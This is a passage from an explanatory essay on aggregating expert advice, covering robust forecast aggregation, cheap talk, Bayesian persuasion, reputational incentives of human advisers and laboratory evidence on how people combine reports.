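When the experts disagree, the rule that achieves 1/3 adds up the probabilities they each give that the other will recommend acting. The listener acts if the sum is at most 1 and doesn't otherwise. For example, one marketing expert recommends launching a product now and gives a 40% chance that his colleague will too. The colleague recommends delay and gives a 20% chance that the first expert will recommend launching. The sum is 0.6, so the company should launch. The first expert had given a 60% chance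 to his colleague's answer, so he was less surprised by it than the colleague was by his. Pan and colleagues note that the rule is equivalent to choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than predicted. Prelec and colleagues showed that choosing this answer can identify the truth in an unlimited crowd.

Two experts give a listener much less information. In the worst cases for a listener who randomizes, one expert knows the state and the other knows nothing, and their predictions don't reveal which is which. The rule can even do harm when the two experts are equally good, because its regret is still 1/3, compared with 0.172 for always following the same expert.

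Probabilities carry more information than recommendations, but their meaning depends on the prior. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli and colleagues consider a listener who hears two experts' probabilities without knowing their shared prior, and measure her regret by squared error. If the experts' evidence is unrestricted, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always announcing 0.5, which has a regret of 0.25. The worst case is the earlier example of two random bits that reveal the state only when combined.

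She can do far better if one expert knows everything the other does, even if she can't tell which one. The lowest possible regret is then about 0.0225. Averaging has a regret of 0.0625 here, because if one expert knows the state and the other announces 0.5, the average is always 0.25 away from the truth. Adopting the more extreme forecast is worse, with a regret of at least 0.071, because the less informed expert is sometimes the more confident.

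If the experts are conditionally independent, the listener can use the average of their forecasts as a guess at the prior and then apply Bayes' rule, which has a regret of 0.0260. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, treat the problem as a game between the listener and an opponent who chooses the experts' evidence, and compute a rule with a regret of 0.0226. When both forecasts are close to 0 or 1, this rule gives a more extreme answer than earlier rules. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* gives the first explicit formula with a regret slightly below 0.0226. The formula is a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds. The paper also covers cases where the event remains uncertain even when the state is known, as when the state of the atmosphere only makes rain more or less likely.

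| What the listener knows about two experts | Lowest regret achieved | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One knows everything the other does | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| They are conditionally independent | just under 0.0226 | 0.0225 |
| The same, but the state leaves the event uncertain | 0.0255 | 0.0234 |

These small errors can still lead to bad decisions. A squared error of 0.02 is an error of about 0.15 in the probability, which can change the decision near a threshold. Guessing the prior from the average always gives an answer between the two forecasts, so when A and B both announce 0.571, it gives 0.571, and the investor never invests and loses the full 8.4.

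Adding more experts doesn't solve the problem either. Arieli and colleagues prove that as the number of conditionally independent experts with the same reporting distribution grows, the lowest possible regret rises toward 0.25. The listener lacks the prior, but she can often find it from past forecasts. A Bayesian expert's forecasts average out to his prior, so if A has announced 0.571 for 56% of projects and 0.182 for 44%, his prior is 0.4. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* notes that such a record makes the standard independent case trivial. Without independence, her regret may still be 0.25.

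Some assumptions lie between independence and no restrictions. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) assume that experts are substitutes in a particular sense, so that each further one adds less. They measure how much a listener's accuracy improves on the prior's, as a share of the improvement possible with all the evidence. With two experts, following one at random secures at least 50% and averaging secures 70.6%. A listener who knows the prior can secure 76% by multiplying the average's distance from it by a fixed factor. The best factor depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. It is 1 if they have the same evidence, which leaves the average unchanged, and 2 in one example with independent evidence. A compromise between these factors secures 8/9 of the possible improvement in both cases.

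### What a prior assumes and what the worst case gives up

If A and B are independent, an investor who follows only the best source gives up 8.4 at a prior of 0.4, 5 at 0.5, nothing at 0.6 and 4.2 at 0.8. In return, she is protected against joint distributions that may be far-fetched. In the one where investing after two endorsements loses 11, B also endorses three quarters of the bad projects that A endorses but only half of the good ones. To take that case seriously, she would need some reason to think that the experts agree more readily when they are wrong. The protection may be worth the loss for a rule that officials will apply to thousands of patients, with no data on how often two symptoms occur together. An investor who knows where her advisers get their information has less reason to follow only the best source.

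A prior over dependence also has a weakness, because the answer depends on which possibilities she includes. She needs a probability of independence above 0.26 if copying is the only alternative, but above 0.57 if the only alternative is the distribution that loses 11.

She doesn't have to list every possibility, though. Let $x$ be the probability that both experts endorse a good project and $y$ the probability that both endorse a bad one. At a prior of 0.4, investing after two endorsements has an expected payoff of

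$$0.4\times100\,x-0.6\times150\,y=40x-90y.$$

Only her average estimates of $x$ and $y$ matter, however many joint distributions she considers possible. She knows from the experts' separate records that $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. If she is confident that fewer than 17% of bad projects get both endorsements, she should invest after two endorsements wherever $x$ falls in that range. If she thinks more than 27% do, she should not invest.

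She can even get an answer by counting how often both experts say "for", without learning how any project turned out. At least 40% of good projects, or 16% of all projects, must get both endorsements. If fewer than 26.7% of all projects get both, more than 60% of those must be good, and she should invest in them. At most 24% of all projects can be both good and endorsed by both experts, so if more than 40% of all projects get both endorsements, fewer than 60% of those are good and she should not invest. Both experts endorse 26.4% of all projects if A and B are independent, and 42% if B copies A. These rates are so close to the limits of 26.7% and 40% that she would need a long record to be sure. Between the limits, she still has to judge how often the experts make the same mistakes.

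## How do experts' incentives empty their reports of information?

An expert's record is a poor guide to his next report if he has since acquired a reason to mislead the investor. He now chooses how likely he is to give each report in each state, and she has to infer those probabilities from what he wants and how he expects her to react. If his incentives lead him to give the same report in every state, she learns nothing from him, however much he knows.

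### An adviser who may be biased

Suppose a broker knows whether the project is good. With probability $b$ he earns a hidden commission and says "for" regardless; otherwise he tells the truth. He therefore endorses every good project and a share $b$ of the bad ones. His "for" has a likelihood ratio of $1/b$, and his "against" proves the project is bad, because he never says it about a good one.

The investor's prior odds are 2/3 and she needs odds above 3/2, so a "for" persuades her only if

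$$\frac23\times\frac1b>\frac32,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b<\frac49$$

The broker's advice is worth $40-90b$ to her if $b$ is below that limit, and nothing if $b$ is above it. If $b$ is one half, his "for" raises her probability to 0.571, no higher than A's "for" does, even though the broker knows the answer and A doesn't.

A lawyer also knows the state, but with probability $b$ he fears being blamed for a bad deal and says "against" regardless. Otherwise he tells the truth. His "for" is conclusive because he says it only when the deal is good, while his "against" is weak evidence because he may say it in either case. The table gives the value of each adviser when $b$ is one half.

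| Adviser | Value at prior 0.4 | Value at prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Broker, who leans toward "for" | 0 | 22.5 |
| Lawyer, who leans toward "against" | 20 | 10 |

At 0.4 she needs a credible "for", which only the lawyer can give. At 0.7 she needs a credible warning, and the broker's warning is stronger. In each case she does better with the adviser who shares her inclination. Calvert (1985) reached this conclusion for political leaders in *The value of biased information*, showing that a rational decision maker should, in some reasonable circumstances, seek advice that leans her way even if it costs no less than other advice. Suen's argument for like-minded advisers, described earlier, has the same basis.

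*Audi Alteram Partem*, an experiment on choosing between two sources with opposite biases, uses a similar model, in which a source reports the truth when informed and its favorite state when not. In this model, a Bayesian should choose the source that leans her way unless the other is sufficiently more reliable. For the investor at 0.4, the broker is the better choice only if his chance of bias is less than 4/9 of the lawyer's.

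In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's dangers in a way a neutral adviser's can't. This holds only if the neutral adviser has imperfect information, like the bold analyst described earlier, because a recommendation from a neutral expert who knew the state would be conclusive either way.

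### Talk that costs nothing

The broker's advice was useful because he might have been honest. Suppose instead that the investor knows he earns 5 whenever she invests and nothing otherwise. Game theorists call his advice *cheap talk* because it costs him nothing to give and she can't verify it. If she invested whenever he said "for", he would say it about every project, so the recommendation's likelihood ratio would be 1.

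An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each person, in which neither could do better by changing only their own. Cheap talk always has an uninformative equilibrium, called *babbling*. In it, the decision maker ignores the expert's report, so he has no reason to make it depend on the state. Since the report doesn't depend on the state, she has no reason to use it.

At a prior of 0.4, the investor gains nothing from the broker's reports in any equilibrium. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state must be indifferent among all the messages he sends. The broker would drop any report that made investment less likely than another report would, so every report he uses must give the same chance of investment. The investor's possible posteriors average 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.4 or lower, and she stays out after the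 report that produces it. She must therefore stay out after every report.

A small stake in the outcome can make the broker truthful. If he also bears 4% of her gains and losses, a bad project costs him 6, which is more than his commission, so he tells the truth. At 3%, it costs him only 4.5, so he says "for" every time. With two states, two actions and an expert who knows the state, the expert's report either reveals the state or contains no useful information, depending on his incentives.

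An expert discloses part of what he knows when the investor must decide *how much* to invest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) studies an expert who knows a quantity and prefers a somewhat different action than the listener does. In equilibrium, he reveals only which of several intervals contains the quantity. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a compact solution for a standard case, which applies to an investor as follows.

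Suppose the best amount for an investor to invest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million, and her loss is the square of her error. The expert knows the best amount but always wants her to invest 100,000 more than that. He can't credibly tell her the best amount, because if she believed him, he would add 100,000, and if she subtracted 100,000 to allow for that, he would add 200,000.

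He can credibly say "low" or "high", though, if "low" means below 300,000 and "high" means above it. She then invests the midpoint of the interval, 150,000 or 650,000. If the expert knows that the best amount is exactly 300,000, he wants her to invest 400,000, which is halfway between the two midpoints, so he is indifferent between the reports. If the best amount is lower, he prefers "low", and if it is higher, he prefers "high", so he has no reason to lie. Hearing his report reduces her expected squared error by 63%.

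The intervals are unequal because he wants to exaggerate upward. Let $k$ be the difference between the amounts the two of them want, as a fraction of the whole range. Each interval must be $4k$ longer than the one below it, so $j$ different reports fit into the range only if

$$k<\frac{1}{2j(j-1)}$$

An equilibrium with two different reports requires a difference below 250,000, one with three requires a difference below about 83,000, and one with four requires a difference below about 42,000. At 250,000 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that communication becomes more informative as the two people's preferences become more similar, provided that they coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. They may not, because babbling is always an equilibrium too. But under the same assumptions, both would prefer the most detailed equilibrium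 if they could choose before the expert learns the quantity.

### A second interested expert

Two advisers who may be honest can be worth consulting even if they share the same bias. Suppose the investor, whose prior is 0.4, hears from two brokers, each with an independent 50% chance of receiving a hidden commission. One endorsement would not persuade her, but two multiply her odds by 4 and raise her probability to 0.727, so consulting both brokers is worth 17.5. If one company pays both brokers or neither, the second endorsement adds no information.

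Opposed leanings also have no special merit in this setting. A broker and a lawyer together are worth 20, the same as the lawyer alone, because her probability that the project is good returns to 0.4 when the broker says "for" and the lawyer says "against". Two lawyers with independent fears are worth 30, because a "for" from either proves that the project is good.

The results differ when the decision maker knows for certain what both experts want. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's problem to two experts consulted in turn. She never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. This is because the second expert wants to correct the first's exaggeration only if it harms his own interests.

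A single round of advice does not reveal everything in either case. When the experts have opposed biases, a longer debate that allows rebuttal can reveal everything. This is a reason to let rival advisers answer each other rather than only collect one statement from each. Full revelation depends on each expert sharing some of the listener's interests. A broker who always wants the listener to invest and a rival who never does would each say the same thing in every state, so the listener would learn nothing from hearing them argue without evidence.

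### Persuasion by design

An expert who wants her to invest would do better if he could limit his freedom to lie. Suppose he designs a test of the project in advance and must publish its result. He chooses a test that always passes good projects and passes 4/9 of bad ones, so its results have the same distribution as the reports of the broker with $b = 4/9$.

The test passes a project with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 2/3. After a pass, the probability that the project is good is 0.4 ÷ 2/3 = 0.6, exactly her threshold. If she invests when indifferent, she invests two-thirds of the time, although only 40% of projects are good. She would invest 40% of the time if the test always revealed the truth, and never if there were no test.

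He can't do better than this, because her average posterior is 0.4 and she invests only at posteriors of 0.6 or more. The probability of investment times 0.6 therefore can't exceed 0.4, so that probability is at most 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

Her expected gain on good projects is 0.4 × 100 = 40 and her expected loss on bad ones is 0.6 × 4/9 × 150 = 40, so she gains nothing from the arrangement. The test is informative, since a fail proves that the project is bad, but no result raises her belief above the threshold.

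*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the problem with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

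Two features of the example hold generally. When the listener takes the action the designer likes least, she is certain it is right. In the investor's case, the test never fails a good project, because failing one would lose the designer a possible investment. When she does what he wants but remains unsure, she is indifferent between two actions. If she were more confident than that, he could pass more bad projects and she would still invest. If her prior were already 0.7, he would have no reason to run a test.

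The result depends on Kamenica and Gentzkow's commitment assumption, that the expert can't distort or conceal the outcome once he knows it. This holds, for example, when the law requires a prosecutor to report everything he finds. Without that assumption, an expert who saw a bad outcome would report a good one, and his report would become cheap talk.

The investor can do better if she can make commitments too. If she could commit to investing only after a test that passes at most 10% of bad projects, he would offer one that passes exactly 10%, and that test would be worth 31 to her.

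She could also consult another expert, B. A pass on the persuader's test leaves her belief at 0.6. B's report is then worth 18 to her, so having B available is worth 12 on average, provided that his report is conditionally independent of the test. The test and B's report are each worth nothing alone. However, a persuader who knew about B would design a different test, so she may then gain less.

### Experts who want to look able

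An expert with no stake in the project may still care what people think of his ability. Suppose an analyst is equally likely to be able or a guesser. An able analyst's findings are right 90% of the time, and a guesser's are right half the time. Nobody, including the analyst, knows which he is. On average his findings are right 70% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. People later learn whether the project was good, even if the investor stayed out, and compare this with what he reported.

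If they believe that the expert reports his findings honestly, being right raises their probability that he is able from 0.5 to 0.64, and being wrong lowers it to 0.17. He therefore wants to name whichever state he considers more likely, given both his finding and the prior. When the prior is 0.75, the project is still 56% likely to be good after an unfavorable finding, so he says "for". The investor would have wanted to know about the unfavorable finding, since 56% is below her threshold. His honest findings would be worth 3.75 to her at this prior, but his report is worth nothing if he says "for" whatever he finds.

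In this example, honest reporting serves the analyst's reputation only when the prior is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, a finding that contradicts the prior is more likely to be wrong than right. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes the general problem. An expert who wants to seem well informed typically doesn't want to reveal what he observed, and in equilibrium he can credibly convey only part of it. His incentive to misreport depends on the kind of information he has, so he doesn't always shade his reports toward the prior.

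Their earlier *Professional Advice* (1999) considers an expert whose evidence can have any strength and who can choose from any number of messages. In the most informative equilibrium, he uses at most two of them. He can convey which way his evidence points but not how strongly, so his forecasts are systematically less precise than honest ones. An analyst who grades projects from 1 to 5 may therefore say only "for" or "against", even if the investor asks for the grade.

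*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the theory in a laboratory. One participant received private information about a state and sent a message. Another then saw the true state and judged how well informed the sender was. As the theory predicts, senders were more truthful when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators expected the truth. The experiment also found two patterns that the standard theory doesn't predict.

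### The safe recommendation

The analyst's reputation was at stake whatever he said. But more often, people see how a project turns out only if someone invests in it, so an expert who recommends against investing can't be proved wrong.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, assume that safe advice leaves an expert's reputation where it was, while risky advice raises it after a success and lowers it after a failure. Let $u$ be what he gains in reputation from a success, $v$ what he loses from a failure, and $w$ any bonus for success. He recommends investing when his probability that the project is good is at least

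$$\frac{v}{u+w+v}$$

This is the investor's formula $l/(g+l)$ with the expert's gains and losses in place of hers. If he gains 20 from a success and loses 60 from a failure, his threshold is 0.75, like that of the cautious analyst described earlier. A success bonus of 20 would lower it to 0.6.

Lukyanov and Vlasova find that the threshold rises with reputation if an eminent expert has relatively more to lose from a failure. They predict that senior advisers recommend risky options less often than junior ones but succeed more often when they do. Suppose an eminent expert gains 10 from a success and loses 70 from a failure, so his threshold is 0.875. If he grades projects from 1 to 5 like the analyst in the section on recommendations, even a 5 raises a prior of 0.4 to only 0.824. He therefore recommends against every project, and his reports carry no information.

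They suggest that eminence also makes experts cautious because clients follow their advice more often, which makes failures more visible. But in their formula, the chance that a client follows the advice cancels out because it scales the possible gain and loss equally. Their result therefore depends on the assumption about how success and failure affect reputations at different levels. They acknowledge that the relationship between eminence and caution can reverse when that assumption fails.

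*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) derives the expert's caution from Bayes' rule instead of assuming it. In the model, able experts receive more informative signals, the expert doesn't know his own ability, and he and the organization would agree about every project if he had no career to protect. Averaged over all the projects he recommends, his expected reputation after the outcome equals his reputation before it. The weakest project he is willing to recommend is less likely to succeed than the average one, so recommending it lowers his expected reputation, while turning it down does not. He therefore turns down some projects that he and the organization both consider worthwhile.

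They prove that a payment after a failure is a cheaper remedy than a bonus for success. For example, the investor may want to lower the expert's threshold from 0.75 to 0.6. On a project with a 0.6 chance of success, his expected change in reputation is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 60 = −12, so she must offer him an expected payment of 12. She can do this by paying him 20 after a success or 30 after a failure.

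| Payment | Expected payment on a project at 0.6 | Average cost per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 after a success | 12 | 14.9 |
| 30 after a failure | 12 | 7.7 |

The last column assumes that 74.3% of the projects he recommends are good, as for the matching analyst in the earlier table. Most of the success bonus goes to projects he would have recommended anyway, while the failure payment goes mainly to the doubtful projects it's meant to encourage him to recommend. A failure still costs him 60 − 30 = 30, so the payment doesn't reward him for bad advice.

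Lukyanov and colleagues mention non-cash forms of payment, such as guaranteeing continued employment or evaluating an adviser by whether his recommendation was defensible when he made it. They show that an organization should never remove the distortion completely, because at the ideal threshold, a little extra caution sacrifices almost no project value but saves an appreciable amount in payments. Their remedy is less reliable if the adviser knows his own ability. They cite work by Chen showing that he may then recommend too many risky projects instead of too few.

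### Keeping the outcome from revealing ability

Experts can also protect their reputations by making their advice harder to judge. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares the recommendation "invest" with a conditional one, such as "invest if the supplier signs". The condition predicts success only if the expert is competent, so the result is evidence of whether he is. If he fears losing reputation much more than he values gaining the same amount, he leaves the condition out, even though he wants the client to choose correctly and she could understand the longer advice.

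A client's hard work can have the same effect. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a project succeeds only if it is good and the client makes enough effort. When effort becomes easier, she works harder, so people blame a failure more on the advice and less on the execution. In some cases the expert then withholds his advice permanently, and the easier effort leaves the client worse off. This happens only if the expert has strong career concerns and dislikes income risk.

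The prospect of a second check can make an expert more willing to recommend a project. In Liu and Sanyal's *When Second Opinions Hurt* (2011), the principal can cancel a project after bad interim news, and then nobody learns whether it would have worked. Less well informed experts therefore recommend the project more often, because cancellation may spare them a visible failure. Lukyanov and colleagues find that a confidential internal review can help for the same reason when experts are too cautious. A review with public vetoes helps less, because a veto then damages the expert's reputation as a failed launch would.

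### What to tell an expert before he advises

The investor may know something that affects how much her expert wants to exaggerate. Jain and Roy consider a manufacturer deciding how much capacity to build. Its regional manager knows the local conditions, and headquarters can commission a study of future demand. When demand looks strong, the manager wants to expand by more than headquarters does, so good news about demand makes his account of local conditions less credible. The study changes only how far apart he expects the two sides' preferences to be, not what he knows about local conditions.

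In Jain and Roy's main example, on the same scale as before, the conflict is 24,900 if demand is weak and 260,000 if it is strong, and averages 80,000. The table shows what the manager can credibly convey when both sides see the same study.

| Study | Expected conflict after each result | Reports the manager can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 3 |
| Reveals demand fully | 24,900 or 260,000 | 5 or 1 |
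| Best study | About 27,000 or 146,000 | 4 or 2 |

No study can reduce the average conflict, so headquarters can only choose how to spread it across results. With full disclosure, the manager can say nothing credible when demand is strong. The best study makes headquarters' forecast less precise, so that the manager can credibly send two different reports in that case but can make one fewer distinction when demand is weak. The better advice more than makes up for the less precise forecast. The expected loss is about 6% lower than with full disclosure and 11% lower than with no study.

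If headquarters can keep the detailed data and give the manager only a coarser summary, it avoids making its own forecast less accurate, because his incentives depend only on what he has been told. Jain and Roy find that a blurred study is best in about 38% of the cases they computed, with moderate gains. If a neutral mediator relays the manager's advice in the best possible way, full disclosure is optimal and there is no reason to blur. There is also no reason to blur if the two sides fall into uninformative babbling after the results the study was designed to produce.

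## Do people combine reports as Bayes' rule requires?

An investor with two honest, well-informed experts can still make mistakes when combining their reports. In experiments, few people give the Bayesian answer. Many average the figures they hear, which gives too little weight to the agreement between independent reports. Many also count the same evidence more than once because they overlook that several reports draw on it.

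### Two positive tests, again

Piccione and Rubinstein put their screening problem, with its predictive values of 70% and 20%, to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia. The students read a plain-language account of conditional independence. They also read that "a very small proportion" of newborns have the trait, instead of the 1% base rate that makes the correct answer 98.3%. Even if the proportion is as high as 5%, the correct answer is at least 91%. Of 93 students, 3% gave an answer that high.

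Another 94 students answered the same question with a base rate of 20%, which makes the weaker test uninformative and the right answer 70%.

| Answer | How a student might get it | Share when the trait is very rare | Share when the base rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Multiply the two figures | 14% | 10% |
| 20% | Repeat the base rate or the lower figure | (counted under "other") | 13% |
| 45% | Average them | 20% | 9% |
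| 70% | Take the larger | 14% | 17% |
| Above 70% | Various | 20% | 16% |
| Other | | 32% | 36% |

The 17% who answered correctly in the last column may not have understood the problem any better than the other students. Almost as many students answered 70% when that answer was wrong, so most of the 17% could have just taken the larger figure. Only about a fifth of the students asked about a very rare trait saw that two positive results are stronger evidence than either alone. Some of these students answered 76%, which is the chance that at least one test is right if the tests' errors are unrelated.

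Changing the numbers or the story made little difference. 1% of students were right when the predictive values were 80% and 60%, and 1% were right when the question was about which undergraduates go on to graduate school. Piccione and Rubinstein also asked 92 students about two newborns, one with figures of 70% and 20% and the other with 50% and 40%. About 60% applied the same simple rule to both newborns, and half of these students averaged the figures. Nobody gave the correct answers.

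The students had no financial reason to think hard, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. Each student in New York received $10, and one in ten in East Anglia received £20. The typical student spent about two minutes on the question. The phrase "a very small proportion" also gave careful students no number to put into Bayes' rule, though the students who did get a number hardly did better. Piccione and Rubinstein don't treat the percentages as estimates of how common each rule is outside the laboratory. They wanted only to show that most people use a few simple rules that conflict with Bayes' rule.

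These rules would cost the investor money. At her prior of 0.4, she loses the 8.4 that the independent pair is worth if she averages the probabilities that A and B announce, multiplies them, or takes the larger one, because her probability never rises above 0.571 and she needs 0.6 to invest. If she uses the rule that gives 76% in the screening problem, she invests too often. Her probability is then above 0.6 whenever at least one expert is favorable, and investing in all those projects loses her 15.4 on average.

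### When people average and when they don't

Budescu and Yu (2006), in *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, studied people who made many decisions using forecasts from two or three advisers. The advisers had seen diagnostic cues that overlapped to varying degrees. Budescu and Yu compared the participants' judgments with a simple average and with a naive form of Bayes' rule that treats the advisers as conditionally independent. Overall, the judgments were closest to the average. They moved toward naive Bayes when the advisers gave extreme forecasts that agreed, and stayed near the average when the advisers disagreed.

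This pattern is more sensible than always averaging, because averaging does the least harm when advisers disagree, as it did with A and B. But people who switch rules this way become most confident when advisers agree, and advisers who have seen the same cues will often agree for that reason alone.

How people combine reports also depends on the form of the reports. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a 2021 paper by Mislavsky and Gaertig whose title summarizes its result: "60% and 60% is 60%, but likely and likely is very likely." People seem readier to treat a second opinion as additional evidence when it is expressed in words. When both opinions are numbers, people may average them because that is what they usually do with two numbers.

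### What averaging does to a jury

Small errors in combining evidence can have large effects in a group. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of two jurors who initially think a defendant has a 10% chance of being guilty. Each receives an independent signal that is right 90% of the time. Each wants a conviction only if the probability of guilt is at least 8/9, and the court convicts only if both vote to convict.

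A juror's vote makes a difference only if the other juror votes to convict, so he asks what he should believe in that case. If both jurors vote according to their signals, a vote to convict is as informative as an incriminating signal. Either one alone raises the probability of guilt to 0.5, and the two together raise it to 0.9, just above the 8/9 threshold for conviction. Bayesian jurors can therefore follow their signals, and they convict 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. A juror who averages the two probabilities of 0.5 gets 0.5 and votes to acquit. When both jurors average, in the only equilibrium they ignore their signals and never convict.

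Adding jurors doesn't help. Suppose the jury must be unanimous and each juror's evidence can have any strength. As a Bayesian jury grows, its chance of a wrong verdict falls toward zero. In a jury of averagers, the chance of convicting anyone falls toward zero. To see why, let $p$ be the probability of guilt given a juror's own evidence, $r$ the probability given that all the others vote to convict, and $z$ the probability he requires. He votes to convict only if

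$$\frac{p+r}{2}\ge z,\qquad\text{and since } r\le 1,\text{ only if}\qquad p\ge 2z-1$$

With $z$ at 8/9, a juror who averages will vote to convict only if his own evidence puts the probability of guilt at 7/9 or more, however many others are convinced. In a large jury, someone's evidence will almost certainly fall short of that even when the defendant is guilty. The same happens if a fixed share of the jurors average and the rest are Bayesian, because one holdout is enough to acquit.

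Jurors who take the larger of the two figures have the opposite problem. With the same prior and standard of proof, a large jury of this kind convicts every guilty defendant and one in 72 innocent ones. Out of 2,000 defendants, it convicts 200 who are guilty and 25 who are innocent. These jurors consider a wrongful conviction eight times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the 25 wrongful convictions are as bad as acquitting all 200 guilty defendants, and the jury does no better than one that never convicts.

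Piccione and Rubinstein agree with critics that real jurors don't reason about the case in which their vote is decisive. Their result is therefore a poor prediction of what juries do, but it shows how much the standard theory of voting depends on the assumption that jurors are Bayesian.

They reach a similar result for opinions that spread through a population. There are two equally likely states. Each newcomer gets a private signal that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, hears one existing member's opinion, and averages the two. Opinions settle into a stable distribution between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and the share of people who lean toward the wrong state is $\varepsilon$, the same as if nobody had listened to anyone. If everyone were Bayesian, the population could settle on the truth.

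### Counting the same evidence twice

An investor who treats B as independent when B only relays A's endorsements will put too much weight on their agreement. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, call this mistake *correlation neglect* and find that many people make it.

Participants estimate an unknown number, such as how many items are in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produce an unbiased but noisy estimate of equal quality. In one group, participants see all four estimates. In the other, they see A's estimate and three reports, each of which averages A's estimate with one other computer's. They know how the reports are calculated, and they answer test questions to show that they understand. They can recover each hidden estimate by doubling the report and subtracting A's estimate, so both groups have the same information.

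In one task the true number is 10 and the computers' estimates are 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group sees 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's 12 is part of all four figures. In a 2013 version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann report median answers of 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. People end up too high when A's estimate is higher than the others and too low when it is lower.

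Enke and Zimmermann score each participant's neglect from 0, for someone who fully corrects for repeated information, to 1, for someone who treats it as new. The table gives the median scores from their published experiments.

| Version of the task | People in each group | Median neglect, shared source | Median neglect, separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Three times the stakes | 47 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
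| Stated prior and other changes | 48 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| As part of a market | 144 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Simpler | 47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Unlike the students in the screening survey, these participants earned more for accurate answers. In the basic version, those with a shared source earned 10.25 euros on average, while the others earned 12.92. Tripling the stakes didn't help, which suggests that people fail to see the problem rather than decide that solving it isn't worth the effort. They also didn't improve over the ten tasks, although they got no feedback between tasks.

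People differ a lot, which the medians don't show. Enke and Zimmermann sort the participants with a shared source into two types. About 17% remove the repetition almost completely, and the other 83% have an average neglect of about 0.8. In the 2013 version, people with higher cognitive ability neglected the repetition less.

In the market version, groups of four buyers and four sellers traded an asset worth the unknown number. Prices were too high when A's estimate was relatively high and too low when it was relatively low, even though the traders learned the true value after every round. The traders who neglected the repetition most earned the least. Enke and Zimmermann found the same mistake when participants predicted German economic growth from two newspaper articles whose forecasts were related. They suggest that this mistake could also explain group polarization, since members who have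 all received the same information may treat each other's opinions as new evidence. Sobel's explanation, described earlier, doesn't require this mistake, so we can't tell from polarization alone which explanation applies.

In a simpler version of the task, the typical participant made no error (last row of the table), which limits how far these results extend. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that complexity is crucial. They propose that people are less likely to notice double counting when there are more reports to track, and more likely to notice it when the original sources stand out. An investor who hears two experts and knows that one relies on the other may be in the easier situation.

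Their task also differs from the investor's in what counts as a correct answer. When the prior is vague, the Bayesian answer for several equally good estimates of a quantity is their average, so people who average the figures do well with separate sources and badly with a shared one. Averaging is wrong for probabilities based on independent evidence. A habit of averaging could therefore produce both the overly cautious answers in the screening problem and the double counting in this task. An investor who averages probabilities would be right if B only relayed A's evidence and announced the same figure, since the average of 0.571 and 0.571 is 0.571, the correct answer.

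### Discounting what others have learned

People may also give too little weight to evidence that reaches them through other people's choices. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, tested this with 48 undergraduates in groups of six. Each group had to work out which of two kinds of urn the experimenters had chosen. Every urn had one compartment of red and green balls and one of black and white balls, and its kind depended on how the two compartments were matched. As in the earlier example of two random bits, knowing about one compartment was useless without knowing about the other.

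Each student first saw a private draw from the red and green compartment. Everyone then saw 14 public draws and placed bets after each one. When the public draws came only from the black and white compartment, students with different private draws grew more confident in opposite conclusions. This is what Bayes' rule implies, since the same public evidence meant different things to them. When the public draws came from both compartments, the disagreement gradually disappeared.

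Before a final round of bets, the students saw how much the whole group had bet on each kind of urn so far. If everyone had bet sensibly, these totals would have given the students enough information about the private draws to agree. The students still disagreed in 9 of 24 cases. On average, they gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight they gave other students' bets.

Much of this came from the roughly 20% of students who bet clearly on one kind of urn after the first private draw, when both kinds were still equally likely. In the last round, these students gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. The students who had started correctly gave their own bets about 50% more weight than other people's, a difference that could be due to chance.

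Andreoni and Mylovanov compare these weights with equal weighting, which is right only if everyone can count on the others to bet sensibly. A fifth of the students didn't bet sensibly, so the others had some reason to give the totals less weight. They had less reason to ignore the totals entirely, because the majority of bets favored the right kind of urn in 21 of the 24 cases.

Moderately underweighting a report need not change a decision. Suppose the investor has made A's favorable finding herself, which raises her probability to 0.571, and then hears B say "for". If she gives B's report full weight, her probability rises to 0.727 and she invests. If she gives it half weight, by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, she reaches 0.653 and still invests. At a tenth of full weight, she reaches only 0.588 and does not invest.

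### When experts neglect the base rate

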